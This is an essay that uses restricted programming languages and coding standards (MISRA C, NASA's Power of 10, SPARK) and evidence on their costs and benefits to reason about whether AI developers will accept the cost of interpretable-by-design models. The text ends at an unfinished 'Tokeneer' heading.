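# What restrictive programming disciplines suggest about paying for understandable AI

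## Why limiting a language makes programs easier to understand

Most widely used programming languages let their users write any computation that a computer can carry out. Some programmers deliberately restrict themselves by using a language subset, which is a language with some of its features forbidden, or a language designed around restrictions. Well-known examples are MISRA C, a set of rules for the language C with permitted exceptions; SPARK, a language restricted so that engineers can prove things about their programs; and Rust, whose compiler (the tool that turns program text into machine instructions) enforces the restrictions.

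Limiting a language gives up some expressiveness to gain analysability. Expressiveness is the range of programs or computations that a language lets its user write, and how directly. Analysability is how far a person or tool can establish what a program will do without running it on every input. The web standards body W3C (2006) gave general advice on this trade-off in its "Rule of Least Power", which recommends choosing the least powerful language that suits the purpose. Some AI researchers now face a similar choice, because they can restrict a model's internal structure so that people can follow its computation. It is unclear whether competing developers will accept such restrictions, but restricted programming languages offer several decades of evidence on a comparable question.

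### What no tool can decide

Static analysis checks a program's properties from its text, without running it. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) points out that tests can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. A suitable static analysis, by contrast, covers every possible execution. However, a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation limits what static analysis can do.

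Rice's theorem states that if a yes-or-no question about what programs do has different answers for different programs, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem does not apply to questions about the text alone, such as whether a program contains a certain command, which a tool can easily check. Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) lists several questions the theorem does apply to that working programmers care about, including whether a calculation finishes, whether a variable has a value before the program uses it, and whether a program meets its specification.

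Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applied the procedure to itself and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted. The same limit applies to a tool that decides whether a variable x always keeps the same value. If a program sets x to 17, runs some other program P, and then sets x to 18, the value of x changes only if P stops. A tool that was always right about x could therefore always tell whether P stops, which Turing ruled out. A similar construction works for other kinds of behaviour.

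Tools can still be right about a great many programs, but on some programs an analyser for an unrestricted language will be unable to answer yes or no. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) explains that the tool can then suppress the "don't know", and so miss faults, or report a violation or a caution, and so raise false alarms. The theorem affects even rules written with tools in mind. AdaCore, a company that develops SPARK tools, counts 27 of the 143 rules in the 2012 edition of MISRA C as undecidable. The remaining option is to restrict the language until a tool can compute the answer.

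Sound analysis never misses a violation of the property it checks, but it may raise false alarms that engineers have to examine by hand. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues calculate in *Varieties of Static Analyzers* that a false alarm rate of 1% on a program of a million lines would leave 10,000 potential errors to examine. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, general-purpose analysers typically do much worse, raising false alarms on 10% to 20% of a C program's basic operations.

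Many toolmakers therefore give up soundness on purpose. The usual reason, given in *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024), is that developers take a bug finder seriously only if it has few false alarms. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (2018) describes Facebook's detector for data races (faults in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other's memory), which its designers made unsound to minimise false reports and which still had a large effect on industrial practice. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that they knew of no sound whole-program tool for industrial-strength programs in a mainstream language. Particular language features make soundness difficult. JavaScript has a command, `eval`, that runs a piece of text as code, and a practical analyser may assume that it does nothing, because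 assuming that it could do anything would swamp every other result.

Astrée, however, is a sound analyser, and in November 2003 it proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as division by zero. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms. This is consistent with the earlier record because Astrée does not accept all of C. It handles programs without recursion (functions that call themselves) and without dynamic memory allocation (requests for more memory while the program runs), and its makers also built in knowledge of control software. Astrée relied on both restriction and careful approximation, and it isn't clear that either would have been enough alone.

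*Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering* (Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues), the record of an October 2025 research seminar, calls sound analysis indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems. It reports that many companies in other fields still rely on shallow checks of program text.

### One function, written twice

The C function below shows where the difficulty comes from. It fills an array (a row of numbered slots in memory) with the value `x`, from the last slot to the first, and keeps a copy of the old contents. A longer function would go on to use the copy.

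```c
void fill(int *buf, int *left, int x)
{
    int old[*left];
    while (*left > 0) {
        *left = *left - 1;
        old[*left] = buf[*left];
        buf[*left] = x;
    }
}
```

The asterisks mark pointers, which are variables that hold the memory address of another value. Here `buf` points to the array and `left` points to a count of the slots still to fill. Normally, the count falls to zero and the function ends.

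But C lets a caller pass a `left` that points into the array itself. Two pointers to the same place are called aliases. Suppose that the array has three slots, that `left` points to the first of them, which holds 3, and that `x` is also 3. When the count falls to 0, the function writes 3 into the first slot, which sets the count back to 3, so the loop never ends. If `x` is 5, the same write sets the count to 5, and the next write goes to slot 4. The array only has slots 0, 1 and 2, so the function overwrites memory that belongs to something else.

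The function's stack use is equally unclear. The stack is the memory that holds the local variables of running functions, and the number of slots `old` takes up depends on the count at the moment of the call. AdaCore's *Additional Capabilities*, part of the manual for a stack-measuring tool, warns that no one can bound stack use from the program text when the size of local objects depends on an input.

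A tool can sometimes check the callers to see whether the two pointers ever refer to the same address, but William Landi proved that no algorithm can decide this in general. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) lists his result among the basic limits on security analysis. Cousot and colleagues describe how this uncertainty affects a sound analyser. If an instruction writes 42 through a pointer that might refer to any of 1,000 variables, the analyser must assume that any of them may now hold 42. If it had already established that 900 of them were always between 0 and 1, it loses that information, which leads to false alarms later in the program.

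Here is the same task in a restricted style.

```c
#define SIZE 16
static int buf[SIZE];

void fill(int x)
{
    int old[SIZE];
    int i;
    for (i = 0; i < SIZE; i = i + 1) {
        old[i] = buf[i];
        buf[i] = x;
    }
}
```

Now all three questions have answers, and a simple tool can find them.

| Question | First version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Does it end? | Depends on whether the pointers overlap, and on `x` | Yes, after 16 turns of the loop |
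| Can it overrun an array? | Yes, for some callers | No: `i` stays between 0 and 15, and both arrays have 16 slots |
| How much stack does it use? | No limit visible in the text | 17 integers (68 bytes if each takes four), plus a fixed overhead for the call |

The changes resemble the rules Holzmann proposed in *The Power of 10* (2006) for safety-critical code at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The rules require every loop to have a fixed upper limit that a tool can prove, ban recursion, ban dynamic memory allocation after startup, and allow pointers only in simple forms. The rules support one another. Without recursion, a tool can calculate the maximum stack depth a program will need, but if programmers can call functions through pointers, the tool may no longer be able to prove that there is no recursion.

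The restricted function works on only one array of one size, while the first version worked on any. The three answers also do not show that filling the array with `x` was the right thing to do. Reducing a language's power does not by itself make programs easier to understand. The software engineer Jonathan Robie (2006) objected to W3C's rule, arguing that some languages with little power are also complex, hard to read and dangerous. The restriction helped here because it removed the specific features that kept the tool from reaching the answer.

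### Four kinds of cost

"Restriction is expensive" can mean several things, and the people who bear the expense are often not the same people.

The most visible drawback is lost speed. The restricted `fill` works through 16 slots even when three would do. Checking for errors as a program runs also takes time, and Bagnara and colleagues explain that C has no such checks because its designers wanted efficient code without hidden overhead. If an analyser has proved in advance that a program is free of a given error, the program does not need to check for it at run time.

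Writing within the limits takes extra programmer effort, partly because the rules forbid the natural solution to some problems. *NASA has a list of 10 rules for software development*, a University of Otago critique of Holzmann's rules, argues that rewriting a naturally recursive solution without recursion "turns clear maintainable code into buggy spaghetti". If so, a rule meant to help tools analyse programs can make those programs harder for people to read.

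Verification effort is the work of establishing that a program is safe: running the tools, sorting real faults from false alarms, and supplying facts that the tools cannot discover. Restricting the language usually reduces this work, which is much of the reason for doing it. Holzmann reports that the rules left developers and testers with less to establish by other means. But the reduction depends on keeping to the limits. AdaCore's *GNATstack User's Guide* cautions that when a program does not meet the conditions for automatic analysis, finding a reliable limit on stack use may take a fair amount of manual work.

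Switching costs come from leaving behind what an organisation already has. Bagnara and colleagues attribute C's continued wide use in embedded software partly to its compilers for almost every processor, its many supporting tools, and its long history in critical systems. These advantages don't depend on how easy C is to analyse. A company that adopts a subset of C keeps nearly all of them, while one that moves to a new language has to replace some of them and retrain its staff.

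### From languages to neural networks

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically by running the network on examples, measuring its errors and repeatedly making small changes to the weights to reduce them. Most of today's chatbots use transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. It revises those lists through many layers, in which each position can draw on information from others, and then computes a score for every token that might come next. The program that does this is short and readable, but what the model has learned is stored in billions of unlabeled weights.

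Undecidability is not the main reason such a model is hard to understand. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, observe that a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and so always halts. One could in principle check its behaviour by trying every input, but an input of only 300 bits, less than a short sentence of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Undecidability returns when developers run the model in a loop as an agent, unless they force the loop to stop. Melo and colleagues conclude that guarantees should come from the architecture rather than from later checks on an arbitrary model. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such a restriction makes only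 one fixed system checkable and guarantees nothing about what a system that rewrites itself will become. On either view, a network that is certain to halt may still be unreadable, so a useful restriction has to give the computation parts that a person can recognise.

Researchers pursue that understanding in two ways. The first, post hoc interpretability, tries to explain a model after it has been trained without any constraint to make it understandable. A typical method trains a small additional model, called a probe, to detect whether some piece of information is present in the network's internal numbers. The difficulty is faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) notes that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model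 uses it.

A model is interpretable by design if its architecture or training is constrained so that people can understand its computation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for this. The understandable components must be part of the computation that produces the output, so that changing them directly changes the output. These constraints are the counterpart of a language subset, but they restrict a training procedure instead of a human programmer. Interpretability by design can also be combined with post hoc tools, which analyze a model after training and can check whether a model meant to be understandable really is.

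The interpretability cost is the extra compute, extra time or lost capability that comes from building a model to be understandable. It is one kind of alignment tax, which LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety, defines as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. "Aligned" here means roughly that the system pursues the goals its makers intended. The tax can take the form of developer time, computing power or weaker performance. It can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to avoid it, to the loss of all the system's usefulness. A model can be understandable without being aligned, so accepting the interpretability cost only gives people a way to check whether the model is aligned.

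The AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax. Developers and governments can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it. Researchers disagree about how far it can be reduced. Madsen and colleagues report a small penalty that does not grow as models get larger, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) says the cost of understanding models might rise faster than their capabilities.

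The first response depends on what developers will accept. The history of software suggests that industry will treat restricted AI architectures as it has treated restricted programming languages. If so, AI developers will accept or refuse the drawbacks of interpretable architectures in the same circumstances in which software makers accepted or refused restrictions.

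## MISRA C: rules with permitted exceptions

MISRA C is a list of rules for writing C in systems where a fault could cause injury or other serious harm. The MISRA project began in 1990 as part of a British government programme, and its name originally stood for Motor Industry Software Reliability Association. In 1994 it published general guidelines for vehicle software that recommended using a restricted subset of a programming language. Two of its members, Ford and Land Rover, then realised that each was writing its own rules for C. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, they agreed that a joint publication would serve the industry better. Seven main authors from five member organisations wrote the first edition, published in 1998.

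That edition had 127 rules. The 2004 edition had 141, because MISRA dropped 15 rules and added 29, according to Hatton's *Language subsetting in an industrial context* (2005). Since 2012 the totals have been of "guidelines", which are either rules or directives. An engineer can check a rule from the code alone, while checking a directive also requires other documents, such as the design. The current edition, MISRA C:2025, has 225 active guidelines, four more than the 2023 edition, according to *What Developers Need to Know About MISRA C:2025* (2025) by Perforce, which sells checking tools.

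The rules have spread well beyond cars. Bagnara, Barr and Hill (2020), in *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012*, cite a survey of 1,703 designers of embedded software. More than 40% of them based their project's coding standard mainly on MISRA C or on BARR-C, a less restrictive set of rules. MISRA C was the more popular of the two. The survey did not use a random sample, so the figure is only a rough guide. Several safety standards, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles, encourage this use by requiring or strongly recommending a language subset for critical software in C.

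### Categories and deviations

Every MISRA C guideline is mandatory, required or advisory. Programmers may never break a mandatory guideline. They may break a required guideline only with a deviation, which is a documented and justified exception. They should follow advisory guidelines as far as is practical, but they do not need a formal deviation to break one.

MISRA (2020) sets out the deviation procedure in a separate document on compliance. Each deviation record must name the guideline, describe the circumstances, give the reason and list any precautions. The team must also be able to find every place in the code where the exception applies, and a designated technical authority must agree to the deviation. Acceptable reasons can include access to hardware, better overall code quality and the use of code from elsewhere, but not the programmer's convenience. Some exceptions come up repeatedly,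 so an organisation can also approve "deviation permits" that describe them, and later records can refer to these pre-approved permits.

The document gives an invented example in which a vehicle project has to multiply pairs of 16-bit numbers. Code that follows the rules makes the project's compiler call a library routine that can take 100 processor cycles, while the processor's own multiplication instruction takes one. The delay could make the vehicle miss its legal emissions target, and missing it could cost more than $10 million. Changing the processor would cost about $250,000. The team leader therefore requests a deviation, and the engineering director approves it.

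MISRA also marks each rule as decidable or undecidable, depending on whether a tool could always tell if code complies. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022), in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, count 37 undecidable rules among the 158 in the 2012 edition with its later amendments. AdaCore's lower count is for the edition before those amendments. Eleven of the 37 are mandatory, so programmers must never break them, even though no tool can always detect a violation. MISRA suggests writing code conservatively enough that the tool can reach an answer.

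### What three of the rules do

Rule 9.1, which is mandatory, forbids a program to read a local variable before giving it a value. C does not clear the memory it sets aside for such a variable, so the program would typically read whatever an earlier calculation had left there. The C standard calls this "undefined behaviour" and places no limit on what may happen next. If a program obeys the rule, an analyser can trace the value of every local variable back to something the program did. A short function, adapted from MISRA's example, shows why the rule is undecidable.

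```c
int g(void)
{
    int x;       /* x has no value yet */
    f(&x);       /* f may or may not set x */
    return x;
}
```

Whether `g` complies depends on what `f` does, and `f` may be in another file.

Rule 17.2, a required rule, forbids recursion. Like Holzmann's rules, it helps tools calculate stack use. Calls through pointers make this rule undecidable too. Bagnara and colleagues describe a simple check that works around the problem. The tool maps which functions call which, looks for loops in the map, and flags every call through a pointer as a possible violation. If programmers avoid calls through pointers, which MISRA C does not require, the check produces no false alarms.

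Rule 11.4, which is advisory, discourages converting between integers and pointers because the resulting address may not be valid. Embedded software sometimes needs these conversions because many hardware devices have fixed memory addresses. Tools can always find the conversions in the program text. If programmers keep them to a few known places, an analyser can assume that pointers elsewhere refer to ordinary program data, so it needs fewer of the cautious assumptions about pointers that lead to false alarms.

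### A much shorter list

Holzmann designed the Power of 10, his list of rules for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as an alternative to long standards. He argued in 2006 that most coding guidelines had well over 100 rules, that tools could rarely check them thoroughly, and that they had little effect on the code people wrote. A list of ten rules is short enough for programmers to remember. Besides the limits on loops, recursion, memory and pointers, the list keeps each function to about 60 lines and asks for an average of at least two assertions (checks in the code for conditions that should never occur) per function.

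MISRA C lets an engineer who believes a warning is mistaken record the reason and leave the code alone, whereas the Power of 10 requires the engineer to rewrite the code until the warning disappears. Holzmann required this because many developers had dismissed a warning as wrong and discovered much later that it was right. His list also bans function pointers, so a simple check can always determine whether the code uses recursion.

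NASA describes the reaction at the laboratory as positive. Holzmann reported encouraging results from experimental use, but he gave no defect counts.

### Hatton's argument that compliance can add faults

Les Hatton, who had written a book promoting safer subsets of C, became one of the standard's main critics. He ran checking tools on seven commercial packages totaling about 135,000 lines, including an engine management system, a racing car control system and a television set-top box. He then compared the warnings with the number of real faults he expected, based on his earlier measurements of commercial C. Those had found about 8 faults per 1,000 lines, counting only constructs known to cause failures. He estimated that even if MISRA C caught all of these faults, the 1998 edition would produce about 50 harmless warnings for each real fault, and the 2004 edition about 35.

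These ratios depend on the assumed 8 faults, since Hatton did not examine the warnings one by one. His tools could check only about 80% of the 2004 edition because some rules were ambiguous, and the full standard would have produced more warnings. Some of the warnings were unhelpful. For example, the 2004 edition rejects `float32 = 1.5;` because C stores 1.5 in a more precise format and has to convert it, even though the conversion is safe.

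Harmless warnings waste time, but Hatton argued that they also do damage if programmers have to correct them. He relied on a 1984 paper by E. N. Adams in IBM's research journal, which found that about 15% of corrections introduced a new fault of similar severity. Suppose that a tool reports f real faults and g harmless violations, and that each correction has a probability p of adding a fault. Correcting everything removes f faults and adds p(f + g) new ones. The program ends up with more faults than it started with if

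p(f + g) > f, which is the same as f/g < p/(1 − p).

If p is 0.15, the right-hand side is about 0.18, so programmers break even only if there is at least one real fault for every five or six harmless violations. At Hatton's ratio for the 2004 edition, 1,000 lines would contain 8 real faults and 280 harmless violations. Correcting all 288 would remove 8 faults and add about 43. Hatton concluded that enforcing either edition in full was likely to make software worse, and that users would have to choose their deviations very carefully to get any value from the standard.

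The weakest step in Hatton's argument is the value of p. Adams studied fault repairs, and many changes made for MISRA C are simpler. One of the rules that produced the most warnings requires braces around the body of every loop and `if` statement. The chance that adding braces causes a fault seems much lower than 15%, although reorganising a function to have only one exit could easily cause one. At a ratio of 1 to 35, full correction does harm only if p is above about 2.8%. Hatton did not measure p for changes of this kind, so his argument shows that compliance could add faults, but not that it usually does.

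### Do violations point to faults?

Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen measured what Hatton had to assume, using two projects at the chipmaker NXP. Neither project had used a coding standard, so the developers had not already removed violations to comply with one. *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen 2008) examined the driver for a small plug-in card that lets a phone receive television. *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen 2009) repeated the work on a larger and more mature component of NXP's television software.

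In both studies, a tool listed every violation of the 2004 edition in each version of the code. The researchers followed each violation from version to version until someone changed or deleted the line it was on. A violation counted as a hit if the project's records showed that this change had fixed a fault, and as a miss if it was still there in the last version. The researchers then compared each rule's hit rate with the rate expected for randomly chosen lines, which was 17% for the driver.

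| | Television driver (2008) | Television component (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions examined | 214, from August 2006 to June 2007 | About 40, from June 2006 to April 2007 |
| Rules with at least one violation | 72 of 141 | 88 of 141 |
| Rules that predicted faults better than chance | 9 | 10 |
| Rules with no hits at all | 29 | About half of the 88 |

Only rule 8.1, which concerns function declarations, was among the successful rules in both projects. In the driver, 61 of the 72 rules had hit rates below the 15% that Adams found for new faults. When the driver's rules were sorted into three groups, the groups' overall hit rates ranged from 3% to 7%. Lines with violations were therefore less likely than randomly chosen lines to be part of a fix.

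Even among the nine successful rules in the driver, the evidence for four is weak. Each of the four had only two violations, one of which was a hit, and two lines chosen at random would include at least one hit about 31% of the time.

The results for the television component give MISRA C a little more support. Three of its ten successful rules concern conversions between number types, and one of the project's architects had independently linked those rules to known faults. One of the three, rule 10.1, came first in Hatton's list of the noisiest rules in the 2004 edition, so a rule can produce many harmless warnings and still help to locate faults in a particular project. Boogerd and Moonen recommend that teams start with a small set of rules and add those that prove useful in their own code. They warn that following the whole standard may increase the number of faults.

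The method misses some useful violations. If a fix only adds a forgotten check, it changes no existing line, so nearby violations don't count as hits. Violations that point to faults nobody had found by the end of the project don't count either. The studies also cover only two projects at one company, and the results differed between them. Most importantly, neither team was following MISRA C. The studies measure how well violations locate faults in code written without the rules, so they can't show how many faults a team would avoid by following the rules from the start.

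### The case for rules that do not find bugs

Bagnara and colleagues argue that MISRA C is meant to prevent errors from the start and has little in common with bug finding. All three have an interest in the matter, since they work for a company that makes tools for checking MISRA compliance, and two belong to MISRA working groups. In their view, a violation is not necessarily a mistake. A guideline marks something dangerous, which a programmer may do only if it is necessary and safe, and if a colleague can quickly be convinced of both. They compare the process to a guided peer review.

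This gives some rules a purpose that fault counts do not measure. A sophisticated analyser may prove that a variable always has a value before the program reads it, even if the assignments are scattered through nested loops, but a human reviewer could not confirm that in a minute. Bagnara and colleagues therefore prefer to enforce rule 9.1 with a simpler and stricter check, like the one in Java compilers, which rejects some programs that would have worked. On this view, some of what Hatton counts as noise is accepted deliberately so that people can follow the code.

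*A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) sorts the 175 guidelines then in force by the main reason for each. It puts 41 in the group that guards against misusing the language, the compiler or its libraries, which can leave a program with no defined meaning. The rest mainly serve other purposes, so it is not surprising that most violations do not coincide with faults.

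The rules can also make other analysis more precise. Unrestricted pointer conversions and backward jumps are hard to analyse. If programmers avoid them, toolmakers can concentrate on the rest of the language, much as Astrée's makers did.

MISRA accepts part of the argument from Adams. It advises projects to adopt the rules from the start and check code as they write it. It warns that a project that checks late will need a lot of time for rework, which can easily introduce defects. It also says that, for code with a proven record, the risk of adding a fault may outweigh the benefit of compliance. Hatton's calculation therefore applies mainly to projects that make old code comply, against MISRA's advice.

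MISRA has also dropped one of the rules that Hatton criticised. The 2004 edition required every function to have a single point of exit, and this was among his eight noisiest rules. The two NXP projects contained 993 violations of it, and only about eight were on lines that a fix later changed. Qt's *MISRA C:2025* says the current edition has "disapplied" the rule, so MISRA no longer expects compliance, although other safety standards still encourage something similar.

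The defence is reasonable, but Bagnara and colleagues support it with arguments rather than fault counts from comparable projects with and without MISRA C. Industry still adopted the standard widely, which suggests that firms had reasons other than a measured fall in faults, such as the demands of customers and safety standards, or the chance to keep using C and its tools.

### What a claim of compliance establishes

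A project can break required guidelines many times and still comply if an approved deviation covers each violation. It can also set aside advisory guidelines altogether if it documents why. Two compliant projects may therefore contain quite different code. MISRA acknowledges that deviations are easy to abuse without a disciplined process. A customer can limit them in the contract, for instance by making most required guidelines mandatory or by allowing only deviations that match permits agreed in advance.

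A claim of compliance also depends on the tools used to check it. Hatton mentions a 2001 comparison that found very significant differences between tools checking the 1998 edition. The 2012 edition defined its rules more precisely, partly so that tools would agree more often, but tools still vary widely on undecidable rules. General-purpose analysers also disagree. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) describes running several that were all supposed to detect buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of an array. Each gave different results on the same code, and the most rigorous missed a memory leak that another tool found. Because tools differ, MISRA requires a project to have a plan showing how it checks each guideline, and evidence that the chosen tools can detect violations.

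A customer can learn from a well-supported compliance claim which rules the project followed, how it checked them, and who accepted each known exception and why, but not how many faults remain. MISRA states that following its requirements does not in itself ensure error-free software, and it calls compliance "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition" for the quality of code brought in from outside a project. A supplier could therefore comply fully without making its software more reliable, and the customer might not be able to tell.

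No one seems to have published a measurement of how many hours, how much money or how much speed a typical project loses by complying. MISRA says that preparing and reviewing deviations can take experienced staff substantial effort, and that analysis tools take from seconds to days to run. Its example of a 100-fold slowdown is hypothetical and involves a single multiplication. The number of violations gives some idea of how much work a team faces if it adopts the rules late. In NXP's television component, 30% of all lines contained at least one violation.

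## SPARK: a language restricted so that programs can be proved

A program can comply fully with MISRA C and still divide by zero. SPARK's designers aimed for formal verification, in which a tool checks a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a stated specification. They started from Ada, a language created for the US Department of Defense, which once required its contractors to use it. Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings of Southampton University first formalised the SPARK subset of Ada in 1988. The British company Praxis, later part of Altran, developed it for many years, and AdaCore now maintains the main tools.

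### What SPARK takes out of Ada

Most of the features excluded in AdaCore's *Language Restrictions* let a line of code do more than its text shows. SPARK forbids aliases, so a program cannot change one variable by writing to another. Evaluating an expression may not change any variable. The only exception is for calls to specially marked functions, which may appear only on the right-hand side of an assignment. SPARK also excludes backward jumps, which create loops that are hard to identify, and data types for which the compiler inserts hidden calls. Ordinary functions must finish for every permitted input.

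Until 2019, SPARK had no pointers. It now allows them under an ownership policy based on Rust's. If a program assigns pointer X to pointer Y, Y takes over the memory, and the program can no longer read or write it through X. A program can also lend the memory for a limited time, or let several pointers read it while none can change it. Programmers can therefore build simple lists and trees, but not lists in which each item points both forwards and back, because two pointers would lead to the same item.

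SPARK lets parts of a program that run at the same time interact only in a few restricted ways. According to AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, fully supporting pointers or concurrency would make proof infeasible with current tools, or demand too much work from users. AdaCore expects to relax some restrictions as the tools improve.

SPARK has no equivalent of MISRA's deviations. GNATprove, the tool that checks and proves SPARK code, reports every forbidden feature as an error. Programmers can still leave parts of a program in ordinary Ada or C, but GNATprove proves nothing about those parts.

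### From a contract to a proof

SPARK programmers also write more than Ada requires. A procedure's contract can include a precondition, which must hold when the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. A data-flow declaration lists the global variables that the procedure reads or writes. GNATprove uses these contracts and declarations to check each procedure separately, without searching the whole program for possible interference.

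The restricted `fill` function shown earlier could not overrun its array, but its code did not specify its intended result. This simplified SPARK version includes that specification.

```ada
type Buffer is array (0 .. 15) of Integer;

procedure Fill (B : in out Buffer; X : in Integer)
  with Global => null,
       Post   => (for all I in 0 .. 15 => B (I) = X);

procedure Fill (B : in out Buffer; X : in Integer) is
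begin
   for J in 0 .. 15 loop
      B (J) := X;
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (for all I in 0 .. J => B (I) = X);
   end loop;
end Fill;
```

`Global => null` declares that the procedure uses no global variables. The postcondition requires every slot to hold `X` at the end. The loop invariant is a statement that must be true on every turn of the loop, here that slots 0 to `J` hold `X`. The programmer supplies it to help the tool analyze the loop.

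GNATprove turns the code and contract into proof obligations, which are formulas that must be true if the program is correct. For `Fill`, they amount to four claims:

1. `J` is always between 0 and 15, so every write stays inside the array.
2. After the first turn, slot 0 holds `X`.
3. If slots 0 to `J` hold `X` after one turn, slots 0 to `J + 1` hold `X` after the next.
4. After the last turn `J` is 15, so every slot holds `X`.

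To state the third claim as a formula, let B be the array before the next write and B′ the array after it. Then

if B(I) = X for every I from 0 to J, B′(J + 1) = X, and B′(I) = B(I) for every other I,

then B′(I) = X for every I from 0 to J + 1.

GNATprove passes each formula to automatic provers, which search for values that would make it false. Here, such a counterexample would include a slot I, no later than J + 1, that does not hold X. If I is J + 1, the program has just written X there. If I is smaller, the slot already held X and the write did not change it. No such slot exists, so the formula is true for every array and every X.

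This reasoning depends on the restrictions, because in the first C version of `fill`, a write to the array could also change the count of slots left.

Larger procedures produce many more proof obligations, the formulas that must be proved. In *SPARK*, a Praxis Critical Systems brochure about an aircraft project, a procedure with only four branches produces 11. If the provers cannot settle one, the code may be wrong, or the provers may need help. The programmer can correct the code, add intermediate steps, or justify the obligation by hand. Even when every obligation is settled, the proof covers only what the contract states.

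### Five levels of assurance

Teams can choose how much to prove. AdaCore and the French defence and electronics company Thales defined five levels of assurance, each including the guarantees of those below it. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* (Dross, Foliard and colleagues, 2019) describes the levels and Thales's trials of them in 2016 and 2017.

| Level | What it establishes | Effort in Thales's trials |
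|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code keeps to SPARK's restrictions | 300,000 lines of older code: unfinished after the planned 5 person-days |
| Bronze | Variables have values before the program reads them, and data flows correctly | Included in the Silver figures |
| Silver | No run-time errors, such as division by zero or writing outside an array | Less than half a person-day for a few hundred lines; less than one person-day for 7,000 lines of control software |
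| Gold | Chosen key properties, such as a safety rule | 2 more person-days for one property of a code generator's output; less than one more for the control software |
| Platinum | A complete specification of what the program should do | No figure |

Each level adds work, but the amount depends heavily on the code. The control software was easy because engineers could describe its safety rules as a small set of states and transitions, and the provers needed no further help. A numerical routine of fewer than ten lines was much harder. An experienced engineer set up tests for it in less than an hour, but took about ten times as long to write its contracts. The first contract required the routine always to increase a time value. The routine did not do this for very large values, because the computer rounds a small increase away. The tools could not prove the corrected contract either, and Thales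 decided not to pursue Gold for numerical code in the near future.

Reaching Platinum can require writing far more than the program itself. In one verified library of search trees, the contracts were twice as long as the code, and the extra code that guided the provers was five times as long.

Altran normally aims for Silver, even for software of low criticality, and considers Platinum only for the most critical. In a system that helps helicopters operate safely from ships, its most critical parts reached Platinum and the less critical parts Silver. Large programs can also reach Silver. iFACTS, a British air traffic control system with more than 200,000 lines of SPARK, did so with over 120,000 proof obligations.

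These figures come mostly from interested parties. Dross and colleagues work for AdaCore, Thales and Altran, and AdaCore's experts helped with the trials. But Dross and colleagues also report the unfinished conversion and the failed numerical proof, which makes their account more credible.

### The Lockheed C-130J

In the 1990s, Lockheed developed new flight software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. The mission computers and their backups used about 200,000 lines of code. Lockheed adopted SPARK partway through the design, after Britain's Ministry of Defence chose the aircraft and asked for extensive static analysis.

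According to Lockheed, programmers wrote SPARK at nearly the usual speed for Ada, and certification testing cost less than a fifth of the industry norm. Such a large saving is possible because avionics testing is very expensive, and developers may have to repeat much of it after correcting a fault. SPARK removed many faults before testing began. In one case, engineers converted some code to SPARK and within minutes found an error that a week of testing had not found.

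Both figures come from the customer, Lockheed. The company that sold the tools published them in a brochure that does not show how Lockheed calculated them. Besides adopting SPARK, Lockheed wrote its requirements as mathematical tables and built much of the code from templates. In a paper reprinted in the brochure, Martin Croxford of Praxis and James Sutton of Lockheed credit these methods as well as SPARK, and suggest that the proofs were straightforward because the functions were simple.

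It is also unclear how much proof contributed. Croxford and Sutton call it crucial, but Praxis Critical Systems says elsewhere in the brochure that Lockheed did not originally use SPARK's proof technology. If that is right, much of the benefit came from the restricted language and simpler checks of data flow.

More independent evidence comes from Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence technology company that did not sell SPARK. In *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), he compared the anomalies that static analysis had found in military aircraft software.

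| Language | Average anomalies per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| SPARK | 4 |
| Ada | 25 |
| C | 26 to 167 |

By these figures, SPARK had about a sixth of ordinary Ada's anomalies, whereas the Praxis brochure claims a tenth. About 1% of all the anomalies had safety implications. The best Ada program, which was generated by a tool, had 4.8 anomalies per 1,000 lines, almost as few as SPARK.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. In a mailing-list message, Dewi Daniels, who had led one of the teams that analysed the C-130J software, called QinetiQ's analysis flawed because most of the code had not yet gone through full testing. The Praxis brochure, by contrast, says the errors remained after certification. Daniels did confirm that the SPARK program had the fewest anomalies, at 4 per 1,000 lines. This matches the SPARK average, so that average may come largely from one program. Ellims (2019), replying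 to Daniels in *Thorough Test Suite?*, added that the SPARK programmers may simply have been better.

### Tokeneer

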